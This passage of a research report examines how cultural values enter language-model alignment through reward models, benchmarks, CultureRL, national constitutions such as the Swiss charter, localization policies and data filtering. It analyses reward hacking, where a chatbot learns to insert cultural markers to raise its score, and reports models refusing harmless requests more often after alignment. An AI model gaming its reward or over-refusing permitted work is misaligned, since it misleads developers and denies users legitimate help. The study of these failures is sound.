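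Without a profile, all six models favoured responses that gave little importance to God, national pride and respect for authority. Elle, by contrast, found that reward models came closest to the opinions of people from the American South with less formal education. The difference in methods may explain the different results. If a reward model scores all the survey options almost equally, Elle's calculation produces a nearly even distribution, which is closest to whichever group has the most evenly spread opinions. Ghate and colleagues compared full responses, which is closer to what a reward model does in training, so their result is probably the better guide to how a chatbot would change.

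### What CARB tests

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a benchmark for both trained reward models and model judges. Its 8,576 test sets cover everyday knowledge, values, safety, and language such as idioms. Each set contains a question, one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25%. The ten cultures it covers are really language groups. For example, the Arabic part combines Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Jordan.

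Qwen3-235B, acting as a judge, had the best average score at 76.5%. Model judges took seven of the top ten places, and the best trained reward model scored 73.0%. In English, however, a trained reward model led with 77.5%. The best score was 70.4% in Arabic and 85.3% in German. Models did best on safety and worst on values, where their scores also varied most between cultures.

Part of the difficulty with values may come from the questions. In one Japanese example, the model is asked to answer as a Japanese person, on a scale of 1 to 10, whether science and technology are making life healthier, easier and more comfortable. The good answer agrees at about 8, the figure for Japan in the World Values Survey. The bad answers come from characters who distrust technology, including one who misses a slower life close to nature. A Japanese person could sincerely give any of these answers, but a reward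 model is marked wrong unless it prefers the typical one.

Models wrote most of the good and bad answers. For the good ones, strong models received the question and a reference text about the right culture. For the bad ones, models received a text about another culture, such as an American text for a question about China. This method makes it easy to produce thousands of test sets, but they mainly test whether a reward model can tell a Chinese answer from an American one, not whether it can tell a thoughtful Chinese answer from a stereotyped one, which is harder and matters more for the father.

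Students checked a sample of the answers using the source texts and translations back into a language they knew. They agreed 72% of the time on whether the good answers were appropriate and 81% on whether the bad ones were wrong. This check is stronger evidence that the answers fit the source texts than that local people would like them.

### Whether CARB scores predict training results

A benchmark for reward models is useful if it shows which of them will train a better chatbot. Zhang and colleagues tested CARB for this in two ways. In the first, four chatbots wrote 16 answers to each question in three cultural tests, and each of 20 reward models picked the answer it scored highest. The correlation between the reward models' ranking on CARB and the ranking of their picks was 0.34 to 0.83. For M-RewardBench, a general benchmark translated into many languages, it was only 0.02 to 0.41.

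They then used 17 reward models to train copies of one chatbot in Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in the results, while M-RewardBench scores explained less than 10%.

A single reward model accounts for much of that contrast. It scored 31 on M-RewardBench, while the others scored between 60 and 92. If it is left out and the figures are recalculated from the published scores, M-RewardBench explains about 35% of the variation on BLEnD, the test of everyday knowledge, instead of 2%. CARB still explains about two thirds, so it remains the better guide, but by a smaller margin than the original figures suggest. The chatbot tests also largely measure knowledge, including everyday facts and local exam questions, so they don't show that training a chatbot with a reward model that scores high on CARB would improve its advice about families.

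### Reactions to substance and surface

A reward model can choose the right answer for the wrong reason, for example because it contains the word "Chinese". To test for this, Zhang and colleagues took 100 examples in each of Arabic, Chinese and Spanish and altered the good answers in four ways.

| Change | What stays the same | What a sound reward model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the central cultural idea | The culture's name and most of the wording | Lower the score sharply |
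| Remove the culture's name | The content | Change the score little |
| Translate the answer into another language | The content | Change the score little |
| Rephrase the sentences | The content | Change the score little |

They tested five trained reward models and five model judges, measuring how far each change moved the score or, for the judges, the probability of the answer. One trained reward model and two judges reacted mostly to the change of substance, and these also had the highest CARB scores in their groups. The other seven reacted more to the surface changes.

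Two of those surface changes can make an answer worse. An answer in Spanish is less useful to someone who asked in Chinese, and removing a country's name can make an answer vaguer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge both problems but argue that a good reward model should still recognise the same content in another language. In a further test, even the better models scored translated answers inconsistently. Two models built on Llama and Gemma favoured English, while one built on Qwen was most consistent with Chinese prompts.

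The change of substance has a more serious weakness. In the published Chinese example, the original answer describes how Chinese people value collectivism, harmony and family ties, and the altered version replaces these with individualism, personal space and competition. A reward model that has learned only the stereotype of China will pass this test easily. A harder test would keep the theme of family duty and change the advice, for example from dividing the cost of a helper to leaving all the work to the eldest daughter.

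### How training multiplies the markers

A reward model that reacts to surface features does limited harm when it only chooses between two finished answers, but much more when a chatbot trains against its scores, because the chatbot can learn to produce whichever features score highest.

Suppose 30% of a chatbot's answers to Indonesian users mention a local dish or holiday and, independently, 2% discuss the siblings' roles. A surface-sensitive reward model adds 0.4 to the score for mentioning a dish or holiday and 0.1 for discussing the siblings' roles. With $\beta$ at 10, training multiplies the odds of these features by $e^{4}$ and $e^{1}$ respectively. Dishes or holidays then appear in 96% of answers, and the siblings' roles in only 5%. The average reward rises considerably, and a developer watching it would think the chatbot had learned about Indonesia.

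A fairer reward model would only partly fix this. If it gave both features a reward of 0.2, the dishes would rise to 76% but the siblings only to 13%, because the siblings were much rarer at the start. To become as common as the dishes, the siblings would need a much larger reward, or better training examples to begin with.

Direct evidence for this effect is thin. Zhang and colleagues trained a chatbot against a small Qwen judge and describe the result as reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing the intended task. But the training reward rose for about 100 steps and then fell, together with the score on a separate test. In typical reward hacking, the training reward keeps rising while real quality falls. This judge failed to train the chatbot well, but the experiment provides no evidence that the chatbot learned to insert cultural markers.

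### Think-as-Locals: writing criteria before judging

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues train a judge to write down its criteria before choosing. In their method, Think-as-Locals, the judge works through four steps.

1. It decides whether the question calls for reasoning, as in mathematics, or is ordinary conversation.
2. For a conversation, it writes a weighted list of criteria and justifies them, considering cultural awareness where relevant.
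3. It compares the two responses against the list, quoting or summarising each.
4. It names the better response.

For each training example, the judge makes eight attempts, and training favours those with above-average rewards. One reward is for correctness: +1 if the verdict matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. The other is for the criteria. If $z$ is the text that the judge writes before its verdict and $j$ is the correct verdict, with a length of $|j|$ tokens (the units of text a model processes), this reward is

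$$R_{\text{criteria}}=\frac{1}{|j|}\Big[\log p(j\mid x,y_1,y_2,z)-\log p(j\mid x,y_1,y_2)\Big]$$

The reward measures how much the written text raises the judge's own probability of the correct verdict. If the verdict is one token long and its probability rises from 60% to 90%, the reward is about 0.41. If the text makes the correct verdict less likely, the reward is negative.

Neither reward checks whether the criteria are specific to the culture. Both accept any text that leads to the labelled answer, and where the label follows a national average, a stereotype may be the quickest way to reach it. In a published example about Chinese etiquette, the trained judge weights accuracy at 60%, relevance at 30% and completeness at 10%, then correctly prefers the answer that guests should be punctual. These criteria would suit almost any factual question in any country, so the correct choice apparently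 came from knowing the fact or looking for it.

The table shows accuracy on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB.

| Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 62.6 | 78.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 63.6 | 82.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 71.4 | 84.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.0 | 66.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.7 | 49.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 40.1 | 46.6 |

After training, the 7B Qwen judge did better than the untrained Qwen3-235B, which scored 76.0 on these languages. The method also made the judge react more to cultural substance and less to labels, language and wording.

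However, most of the improvement may come from the data. Zhang and colleagues retrained a rival 7B judge, RM-R1, on their training set in a comparable setup, and it reached 75.5. That score accounts for about four fifths of the 16-point gain, which leaves roughly three points for what is specific to Think-as-Locals. RM-R1 also reasons before it judges, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of the data from that of reasoning. Training an ordinary reward model on the same pairs would help separate them.

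The training data also resembles the test. Of about 34,650 pairs, 15,459 came from samples that the team set aside while building CARB, and 11,865 came from CARE's native ratings. A judge trained on answers like CARB's may learn to recognise answers generated from material about the wrong country. This would raise its score without helping it compare two Indonesian answers that are both about Indonesia. A test on pairs that native speakers wrote and ranked, from sources absent from the training data, would be more convincing.

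### CultureRL: rewarding agreement with national norms

*CultureRL* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a chatbot using a judge that scores each answer against norms from the World Values Survey, so the training didn't need preference pairs.

To build the norms, they selected 62 survey questions that countries answer differently, on topics such as gender roles, family duties and morality. They sorted these into eight groups by topic and turned each country's dominant answer into a statement. For every training question, a program finds the closest group and passes that country's statements to GPT-4o-mini, which acts as the judge. It gives +1 if the chatbot's answer supports at least one statement, −1 if it contradicts any, and 0 if it is evasive or unrelated.

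The team trained Qwen 2.5 3B for nine countries on 500 questions per country from CultureLLM's generated data, without the answers. They compared this with supervised fine-tuning on CultureLLM's question-and-answer pairs. Each method produced nine separate models and one shared model. The figures below are averages across the countries, and higher is better in both columns.

| Training | Similarity to survey answers | Content moderation (F1) |
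|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 41.2 |
| Fine-tuning, separate models | 75.9 | 42.7 |
| Fine-tuning, shared model | 79.5 | 42.1 |
| CultureRL, separate models | 79.5 | 48.3 |
| CultureRL, shared model | 82.8 | 48.2 |

On survey answers, sharing one model across cultures improved fine-tuning by about as much as switching to CultureRL did. This is some evidence for using one model for several cultures, but the shared models also had nine times as many training questions, so part of the gain may come from practice with opinion questions in general. Zhao and colleagues don't report how well a model trained for Iraq matches German respondents, which would help separate the effect of practice from the effect of sharing across cultures.

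The survey test is also partly circular, since the norms come from the same survey. The content moderation test is more independent, and CultureRL's lead there is clearer. On the open-ended questions, GPT-4o preferred CultureRL's answers to those of the fine-tuned models for most countries, but GPT-4o's instructions included the norms that CultureRL had rewarded.

The choice of norms affected the results. For Iraq, giving the judge all the norms lowered the survey score from 86.4 to 82.8, and giving it the five norms most similar to each question lowered the score to 72.3. For the United States, all three scores were within one point of each other. Ghate and colleagues' results suggest that judges work better with only relevant information, but an automatic search may not find it.

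Zhao and colleagues found that the judge agreed with human labels on 81% of 101 Chinese examples, so nearly one reward in five may be wrong even for China. They report no similar check for Bangladesh or Iraq.

A more accurate judge would still penalize answers that conflict with the dominant norm. If the German norm is that adult children have a duty to provide long-term care, an answer that suits the many Germans who disagree earns −1. An answer that repeats a norm also earns the same +1 as one that applies it carefully.

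One published example comes close to the father's case. A user asks whether people who have completely cut off their family should still pay for a care home or a funeral. The fine-tuned Iraqi model responds that such a user might feel conflicted and starts listing considerations. The CultureRL model answers yes, with an explanation that family is very important in Iraqi culture and a promise to meet the family's financial needs. Its answer never mentions the estrangement, which was the point of the question. Zhao and colleagues present this answer as the better one because it is decisive and reflects Iraqi values. It also names the culture and repeats a norm, and it would earn the full reward.

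A developer could keep the method but have the judge score whether each answer helps the person asking, using training questions that reflect the survey's mix of views. An answer that lectured someone about a family duty they don't feel would then score lower.

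## Constitutions written for one country or community

CultureRL's judge enforced norms taken from survey majorities, but nobody had decided that a chatbot should repeat them. With a constitution, people explicitly decide how the model should behave and write it down, and the developer uses the text to produce alignment data. Anyone can then read a principle and object to it, which is much harder to do with the numbers inside a reward model.

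### How a written principle becomes training data

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Constitutional AI* in 2022. In its first phase, a model corrects its own answers to follow the principles in a constitution. An Indonesian constitution might include the principle "When a decision affects a whole family, help the user to involve the others."

1. The model answers the question about the father, probably with the care-home checklist.
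2. The developer shows the model its answer together with the principle and asks for a critique. The model notes that the answer treats the user as the only person deciding.
3. The model rewrites the answer so that it starts with how to raise the matter with her siblings.
4. The developer fine-tunes the model on the question and the rewritten answer, leaving out the principle and the critique.

In the second phase, a model judge reads two answers and a principle, and picks the answer that follows the principle better. The developer trains a reward model on these choices and then trains the chatbot to score highly on it, as in RLHF. In other systems, the judge scores each answer separately instead.

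In both phases, much depends on the model that applies the constitution. If it has never learned how Indonesian siblings split the cost of a helper, its revision may tell the user to talk to her family and then return to the checklist. The model also has to interpret the wording, and "Respect the duty to one's parents" could lead to practical help with a hard conversation or a lecture on being a good child. A judge that rewards any mention of a national custom, as some reward models do, will apply even a thoughtful principle badly.

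The main advantage of a constitution is openness. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) points out that people can read a constitution, cite it and argue about it, whereas ordinary preference data leaves the values behind it unstated. The paper's proposal, which uses Denmark as its example, therefore covers how to write the document, not how to train a model on it.

### Apertus and the Swiss AI Charter

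The Swiss AI Charter guided part of the training of Apertus, a Swiss national model. Two technical universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed Apertus with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, and released it in 2025 in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the model and the charter.

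The charter has 11 articles with 68 numbered clauses and is just over two pages long. It draws on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus-building and federalism. Much of it, such as the articles on accuracy and on refusing dangerous requests, would suit a model in any country. Article 7 is more recognisably Swiss, with a preference for consensus over winner-take-all outcomes, for local and decentralised solutions, and for gradual over abrupt change.

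No clause covers elder care, but several are relevant to the father's case. The model should recognise legitimate variation in cultural values (clause 3.3), build consensus (7.1), and respect "individual and collective agency" and avoid paternalism (8.1). A judge could use these clauses to favour either the checklist or a family meeting.

The developers turned the charter into training data in five steps.

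1. **Sorting.** Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, labelled each prompt by how far the answer would depend on a person's ideology or values. It matched 73% of 800 labels from volunteers. The volunteers, all from the two universities, agreed with one another in 66% of pairwise comparisons.
2. **Generating.** Five open models answered each controversial prompt. Some answers came from personas in PersonaHub and some from a persona based on the charter. Apertus itself, which had so far received only supervised fine-tuning, wrote ten more answers to serve as references.
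3. **Scoring.** Qwen3-32B read the whole charter, the prompt and one answer, then rated the answer from 1 to 9 without explaining its choice. The team weighted each number by the probability that the judge gave it, so a judge that put 60% on 7 and 40% on 8 produced a score of 7.4. The judge then compared the five highest-scoring answers in pairs to rank them.
4. **Converting.** The team turned the results into percentiles.
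5. **Training.** Apertus learned from these rewards with a method called Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO).

If $s(x,y)$ is the judge's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $y_1$ to $y_{10}$ are the reference answers, the percentile reward is

$$R(x,y)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\mathbf{1}\{s(x,y_j)\le s(x,y)\}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. An answer that scores at least as high as eight of the ten references therefore gets 0.8.

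Percentiles make the training simpler. In the ideal case, the trained model gives an answer the probability

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{e^{R(x,y)/\lambda}}{\lambda\,(e^{1/\lambda}-1)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting away from it. This is the formula from the start of the report with $1/\lambda$ in place of $\beta$, but now with a known denominator. Percentiles of the model's own answers are always spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their average effect is the same for every prompt. With raw scores, a developer would have to estimate the denominator or cancel it out by comparing pairs, as DPO does.

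The drawback is that percentiles discard the size of the differences between scores. Suppose all ten reference answers about the father comply with the charter and score between 7.0 and 7.1. Their percentiles still run from 0.1 to 1. If the judge scores answers that favour the user's independence a few hundredths of a point higher, training can reward that small difference as strongly as the difference between a good answer and a dangerous one. Apertus used a $\lambda$ of about 0.03 on average, at which a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies an answer's relative odds by 28 at the theoretical optimum. Real training doesn't reach that optimum, but it shifts the odds in the same direction.

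The charter might not apply to the father's question. It was used to score answers to 72,698 prompts, or 16% of the total. The sorting instructions list family structures and cultural norms as signs of a sensitive question, but they also class much everyday advice as nearly neutral, so his question could be labelled either sensitive or uncontroversial. If it were labelled uncontroversial, a general reward model built on Llama would score the answers instead. Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on Llama favour words about individual goals.

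The charter has a smaller role outside the scoring. The fine-tuning data contains about 4.2 million examples, including 226 questions and answers based on the charter. The recommended system prompt (the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation) includes a summary of the charter and a reminder to spell German the Swiss way.

### The residents' survey and the judge test

To find out whether the charter reflects Swiss values, Hernández-Cano and colleagues surveyed 163 residents recruited through the online platform Prolific and a university laboratory. About 88% passed a basic attention check. Respondents read each article in full and chose how often a chatbot should follow it, on a five-point scale from "always" to "never".

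The reported average agreement is 97.3%, but the eleven published rates average 96.4%. Both figures exclude neutral answers. Counting those, about 91% of answers were positive. The sample size is also unclear. With 143 people (88% of 163), one answer would be 0.7% of the total, but the smallest shares in the results are 0.5%, which would require at least 180 people. These problems don't change the main finding that few participants objected to any article.

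It is unclear whether the charter is distinctively Swiss, because nobody outside Switzerland took the survey. The highest approval went to accurate responses, sound reasoning and preventing harm, which people in Jakarta or Toronto would probably approve of too. Each question also covered a whole article of three to nine clauses, so someone who liked consensus but distrusted decentralised solutions could only approve or reject Article 7 as a whole.

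The researchers also asked residents to rank the articles by importance. Knowledge and reasoning came first by a wide margin, and human control and preventing harm also ranked high. Article 7, the one closest to Swiss political tradition, was among the lowest, which suggests that they cared more about a chatbot being correct and safe than about it being Swiss.

To detect a national difference, a survey would need to present concrete conflicts. It might show people in Zurich, Geneva and Lugano two acceptable answers about the father, one starting with his wishes and the other with a family discussion, and ask which they prefer. Asking the same question in Germany and Italy would show whether Swiss respondents agree more with each other than with people across the border who speak their language.

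The check on the judge has a similar weakness. The researchers had Qwen3-32B make good answers worse step by step, then tested whether the judge, also Qwen3-32B, could rank the versions. They asked for damage that was "significant and hard to miss", such as wrong facts, contradictions, missing parts and typos. A judge could pass this test without having read the charter. A better test would use well-written answers that break one clause, such as a fluent and accurate reply that takes sides in a referendum, and compare the judge's scores with those of Swiss readers.

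### Whether the charter changes behaviour

Apertus 1.5, announced on July 24, 2026 (CSCS, 2026), provides some direct evidence. Its developers added a benchmark for adherence to the charter, now called the Apertus Charter. Public AI, which offers the model online, promises stronger adherence in the new version (*With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*). Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) show where the improvement came from in their technical report, *Apertus 1.5*.

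| Training stage | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Preference training without the charter | +22.5 points | +21.3 points |
| Charter training | +9.9 points | +2.4 points, in an experiment after release |

More than two thirds of the 8B model's total gain came from a stage in which the judge was not given the charter and mainly rewarded helpfulness. The team released the 70B model without charter training because early runs had made it worse at mathematics. They later traced the problem to a mismatch in how two training runs split text into tokens.

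The charter stage itself has changed since 2025. In place of a score from 1 to 9, the judge now writes feedback.

1. The model answers a prompt.
2. Qwen3.6-27B reads the answer and the charter, then explains in words how the answer could follow the charter more closely.
3. The model rereads its answer with this feedback added to the prompt, which changes how probable it finds each word.
4. Training moves the model towards those new probabilities when it sees the prompt alone.

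If $f$ is the feedback and $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to token $t$, training reduces

$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,\,y_{<t})\;\Big\|\;\pi(\cdot\mid x,\,f,\,y_{<t})\Big)$$

KL measures the difference between two sets of probabilities and is zero when they match. A score indicates only whether an answer was good or bad. Feedback such as "the user's siblings may have a say" can make "your brother" more likely at the point where the answer turns to visiting care homes.

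However, the 9.9-point gain may reflect better answers in general rather than a more Swiss model. During the same stage, the model's score on AlpacaEval, a general test of chat quality, rose by 10.0 points. Articles 1 and 2 of the charter are about clear, accurate and well-reasoned answers, so a general improvement should also raise the charter score. Separate scores for each article, particularly Article 7, would help distinguish the two explanations.

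The training prompts were also narrow. Xu and colleagues used 8,354 English prompts about safety, which worked better than the alternatives they tried, including PRISM's prompts. These prompts may teach a model what to refuse, but they give it little practice in advising a family in Italian or Romansh. Together, the alignment stages also made both models refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones far more often, which is hard to reconcile with the clause against paternalism.

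*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026), an outside study that tested behaviour the charter covers, found that post-training did not consistently make Apertus 1.5 safer. One test described two people who differed in a single attribute, such as nationality or residence permit, and asked who was to blame for something, without giving any evidence. In 28% of cases, the 8B model blamed the person whom a Swiss stereotype would single out, and in 2% it blamed the other person. Most of the other models blamed the stereotyped person in no more than 15% of cases. The 8B model had charter training, and clause 4.6 of the charter warns against reinforcing such stereotypes. The 70B model, which had no charter training, blamed the stereotyped person in 12% of cases, though its size may explain the difference.

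A controlled comparison is still missing. Developers could train copies of one model on different charters, keep everything else the same, and have Swiss readers compare the answers without knowing which charter each copy was trained on.

### Who writes the principles and what happens to dissent

*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) came closer to that design. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues at Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The researchers turned the widely supported statements into a constitution, and about half of its ideas also appeared in the one Anthropic had written.

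They then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The two did equally well on language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness, but the model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. On contentious topics, it was more likely to reframe the question positively than to refuse. Writing a new constitution can therefore change a model's behaviour, at least modestly.

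The voting system identified two groups with different opinions, and the researchers kept statements that had support in both. This protects a minority from principles it strongly opposes, but it also leaves the most divisive questions out of the constitution. In Germany, a principle that children should care for their parents would probably fail, and so would its opposite. The model would then use its default, which is the checklist.

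Principles can also come from the reasons people give for preferring one answer to another. Annotators for the Community Alignment dataset explained many of their choices in writing. A developer could have a model group these explanations and write a principle for each group, then test whether the principles predict choices the model was not given. Such reasons are closer to real situations than abstract proposals are. For example, an annotator might write "it forgot that her brother has to agree", a concern people would be unlikely to raise in a vote on rules for AI.

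However, the same method could easily produce a bland document. PRISM's participants cited helpfulness far more often than values when explaining their preferences, so principles drawn from similar comments would mostly be about being helpful. If the largest groups of reasons also get the most principles, a reason that matters only to rural families could be left out.

Beltoft and colleagues propose keeping the disagreement in the document. Citizens would suggest and challenge provisions, and a committee of citizens and model developers would give each provision one of three labels. This table illustrates the labels with examples from elder care.

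| Label | Meaning | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | Discussion has produced agreement | Never suggest leaving a frail parent without care |
| Contested | Disagreement about values remains after informed discussion | Whether adult children have a duty to provide the care |
| Underdetermined | The constitution deliberately leaves the matter open | Which country's rules to apply when parent and child live in different ones |

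A contested provision has a main wording and at least one minority wording, each with a record of who proposed it and why. Minority wordings have the same standing as the main one, and the same committee drafts them all so that the minority does not get a weaker text. The committee reviews contested provisions regularly and can make a minority wording the main one. Some courts similarly publish dissenting opinions, which later judges sometimes adopt.

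Recording a minority view alongside the main wording suits the German split on elder care better than any method that produces a single text. A model could present both positions, use the main wording by default, or leave the decision to a person. Beltoft and colleagues leave this choice to those who train and deploy the model, so a recorded minority view may never reach users.

The requirement that a disagreement belong to an identifiable group, and not just to individuals, to count as contested may also be too strict. Two sisters with the same background can disagree about their father, and the committee might have to treat this most common kind of family disagreement as settled.

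The proposal has only been tested in simulation. Beltoft and colleagues modelled 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, half of them developers, over 100 rounds of proposals. Each provision was either harmful or harmless, and honest committee members judged it correctly 85% of the time. A run passed if at least 90% of the provisions in the final constitution were harmless. When hostile citizens proposed harmful provisions, at least 95% of runs passed as long as they made up no more than 55% of the population. When hostile citizens instead flooded the committee with false claims of disagreement, the limit was 80%.

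Much of this strength comes from the assumption that every developer is honest. When developers held three quarters of the seats, the constitution remained almost entirely harmless however many citizens were hostile. When they held one quarter, it typically became entirely harmful once three quarters of the citizens were hostile. If a government appoints the developers, their dishonesty is the danger that most needs testing, and the simulation excludes it.

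The committee couldn't keep up with its workload even when everyone was honest. It could handle 20 items a round, and an average of 465 were still waiting at the end. About 23% of harmless proposals had not made it into the document. The simulation did not include writing actual provisions or training a model, so it can't show whether Danes would accept the results or whether a model could use a minority wording sensibly.

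### Whether models follow the principles they are given

*C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied how to choose principles and how well models follow them after training. Principles that describe desirable behaviour matched people's preferences between answers better than prohibitions or descriptions of character did. But the trained models followed prohibitions well and had trouble following the positive principles.

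Most cultural guidance is about what a model should do rather than what it should avoid, which makes local constitutions harder to follow. "Do not insult the user's religion" is easy to check, but "Help the user to raise the matter without seeming to refuse her brother" requires the model to know what a refusal sounds like in that family. A developer who looked only at average adherence could miss that the model was following the prohibitions but not the positive guidance.

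The researchers also improved a model's safety, with little effect on its general reasoning, by selecting a smaller set of principles from an existing constitution. Adding an article for every custom may therefore be a poor strategy. Writing fewer principles, each with examples of answers that follow it and answers that only seem to, would probably work better. For the principle about involving the family, an answer that only seems to follow it might praise Indonesian togetherness and then compare care-home fees.

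### What a local version may change

A country that adapts someone else's model also has to negotiate with its developer. OpenAI set out its terms in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 6, 2026). In OpenAI's own consumer products, including ChatGPT, localization may affect language or tone but may not change "the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, the response must state what kind of information is missing and why. It must also identify anything added.

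Separate "red lines" apply to every deployment, including those for governments. They rule out uses such as persecution, mass surveillance, manipulation and the erosion of civic participation. OpenAI's first public example is an uncontroversial version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates the local curriculum and teaching methods.

The news outlet Semafor reported a harder case on the same day. According to *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026), OpenAI was working with the technology group G42 on a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates that was expected to be fluent in the local dialect and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped it would express a political line consistent with the monarchy's. G42's chair is the UAE president's brother and the country's national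 security adviser.

The plans were not final, and one person's account of what a government hopes for doesn't show what OpenAI agreed to. OpenAI officials told Albergotti that the special version was for government use, while the public would still have the global ChatGPT, with notices where Emirati law restricts an answer. OpenAI's promise about the balance of facts covers products it offers directly to consumers, so a version run by a government might fall only under the red lines, which are much looser. It is debatable whether a chatbot that repeats the official line to civil servants counts as manipulation.

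Even for consumer products, tone is hard to separate from substance. The distinction works for checkable facts, since no local version should misstate a pension rule or deny that an event took place. But advice about the father is largely a matter of emphasis. An answer that starts with the siblings and mentions care homes last can contain the same facts as the checklist and still lead the user to a different decision. OpenAI's rule forbids much of what would make the answer fit the local culture if the order counts as part of "balance". But treating order as tone would also allow a government to have its critics' views mentioned last.

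The disclosure rule has a similar gap. The model notifies the user if it removes a paragraph about gay rights, but not if it keeps the paragraph and puts it after three others on the importance of tradition.

### Local authority and the government's line

There is a good case for letting countries set their own principles. A developer's defaults are not neutral, as the surveys and reward-model tests earlier in this report show, and the people they affect had no vote on them. Beltoft and colleagues argue that because commercial models are built for use everywhere, they are not fully accountable to anyone in particular. OpenAI acknowledges that few countries can develop a frontier model, so most must either adapt one or accept its defaults. If a public body writes the constitution, people can complain to it, and in a democracy voters can replace the people who run it.

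Local principles can also make advice more accurate. In Singapore, elderly parents who cannot support themselves can apply for a legal order that makes their children pay maintenance. Advice that treats support purely as a personal choice would be wrong there, whatever the user believes about duty.

A government could present its own interests as the culture of its people, even on subjects that don't seem political. For example, the principle that families should look after their own elders may be sincerely held and popular, but it may also suit a finance ministry that doesn't want to pay for care homes. A chatbot trained on this principle could tell an exhausted daughter caring for her parents that asking for public help goes against her culture. Surveys are only a partial check, because people may give the answer they think is expected, especially where disagreeing is risky.

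Separating law, custom and opinion in a constitution would help. In the Thai case from SEA-SafeguardBench, the principle "Thais do not criticise the monarchy" would present a law against insults as a belief that all Thais hold. A more accurate text would identify the law as a law, describe its limits, and record that Thais disagree about criticising the monarchy. The model could then warn a user about the legal risk without claiming that the whole country agrees with the law.

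Publishing a constitution in full would let outsiders check how a government had used its influence. With the text and an open model, researchers could train copies with and without a disputed principle and compare their answers. They can do this with Apertus, because its developers have released the charter, the training data and the weights, but not when a company and a government keep their agreement private.

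Official language can enter a model even when no government asks for it. Between 1926 and 1973, a Swiss foundation took about 600 children from Yenish families, a traditionally travelling minority, in a programme whose official name means "relief work for the children of the road". The Swiss government now recognises this as a crime against humanity. When Otroshi Shahreza asked about the programme by its official name, most models described it as a children's charity. When asked what had happened to Yenish children, Apertus 8B mostly described the forced removals. It could therefore describe the history, but the official name prompted the official account instead. The charter's clauses on accuracy and neutrality did not prevent this, but a Yenish reader would probably have noticed it in the first answer.

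## Filtering and tagging data by cultural content

Developers rarely train a new model on every example they collect. They use filters to choose which examples to include, whether those come from a charter, a survey or annotators in Surabaya.

A developer can filter data for a culture by removing examples that people in that culture would find false or offensive, or by training only on the examples with the most cultural content. Both methods shrink the dataset. With tagging, the developer keeps every example and labels it with its topic and place, so that the model can learn which examples concern, for instance, Indonesian families.

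Filters for quality or language can also remove cultural content by accident. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) recounts research which found that the quality filter for GPT-3's training data favoured text from wealthier, larger and more urban schools. *Data Caricatures* (2025) reports that a block list for C4, a large collection of web text, removes a disproportionate amount of African American Language. *FineVision* (2025) cites an experiment on captioned images in which keeping only the English pairs raised a model's scores on Western-centred benchmarks but harmed its cultural understanding.

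### Where cultural content thins out

*The Culture Funnel*, by Sahu and colleagues at Cohere Labs, measures how much cultural content is present at each stage of training. Cohere's language model Command A tagged 5.6 million items from ten datasets by subject, place and type of cultural content, and also tagged the post-training data by task. The types follow AlKhamissi and colleagues' four categories (facts, values, conduct and bias), plus a looser one for references such as a wedding budget in rupees. Seven of the datasets appear below.

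| Dataset | Use | Items tagged | With cultural content |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining on web pages | 860,000 | 65% |
| Dolci Instruct | Instruction tuning | 1.51 million | 12% |
| UltraFeedback | Preference training | 62,000 | 18% |
| OpenThoughts | Training to reason | 110,000 | 0.8% |
| Aya | Instruction tuning, written by a multilingual community | 134,000 | 68% |
| PRISM | Preference training, with raters from many countries | 8,000 | 50% |
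| ShareLM | Record of real conversations with chatbots | 2.91 million | 24% |

Cultural questions make up twice the share of real conversations that they do of the Dolci instruction set, so a model's training data contains proportionally fewer of them than its users would ask.

The drop after pretraining is probably smaller than it looks. Command A read whole web pages but only the prompts in post-training data, and a long page is more likely to mention a custom or a holiday. Sahu and colleagues assume that any adequate response to a cultural prompt will be cultural too. But a response can also add cultural assumptions to an untagged prompt, as the care-home checklist does.

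### Why the mix of subjects matters

UltraFeedback has a larger share of cultural prompts than Dolci overall, even though its humanities and social science prompts are less often cultural. For each subject, the table shows how much of each dataset it makes up and, after the slash, how many of that subject's prompts are cultural.

| Subject | Dolci | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Humanities and arts | 8% / 49% | 11% / 36% |
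| Social sciences | 4% / 39% | 9% / 32% |
| General | 16% / 28% | 33% / 30% |
| Mathematics | 42% / 3% | 4% / 1% |
| Technology | 8% / 2% | 24% / 3% |
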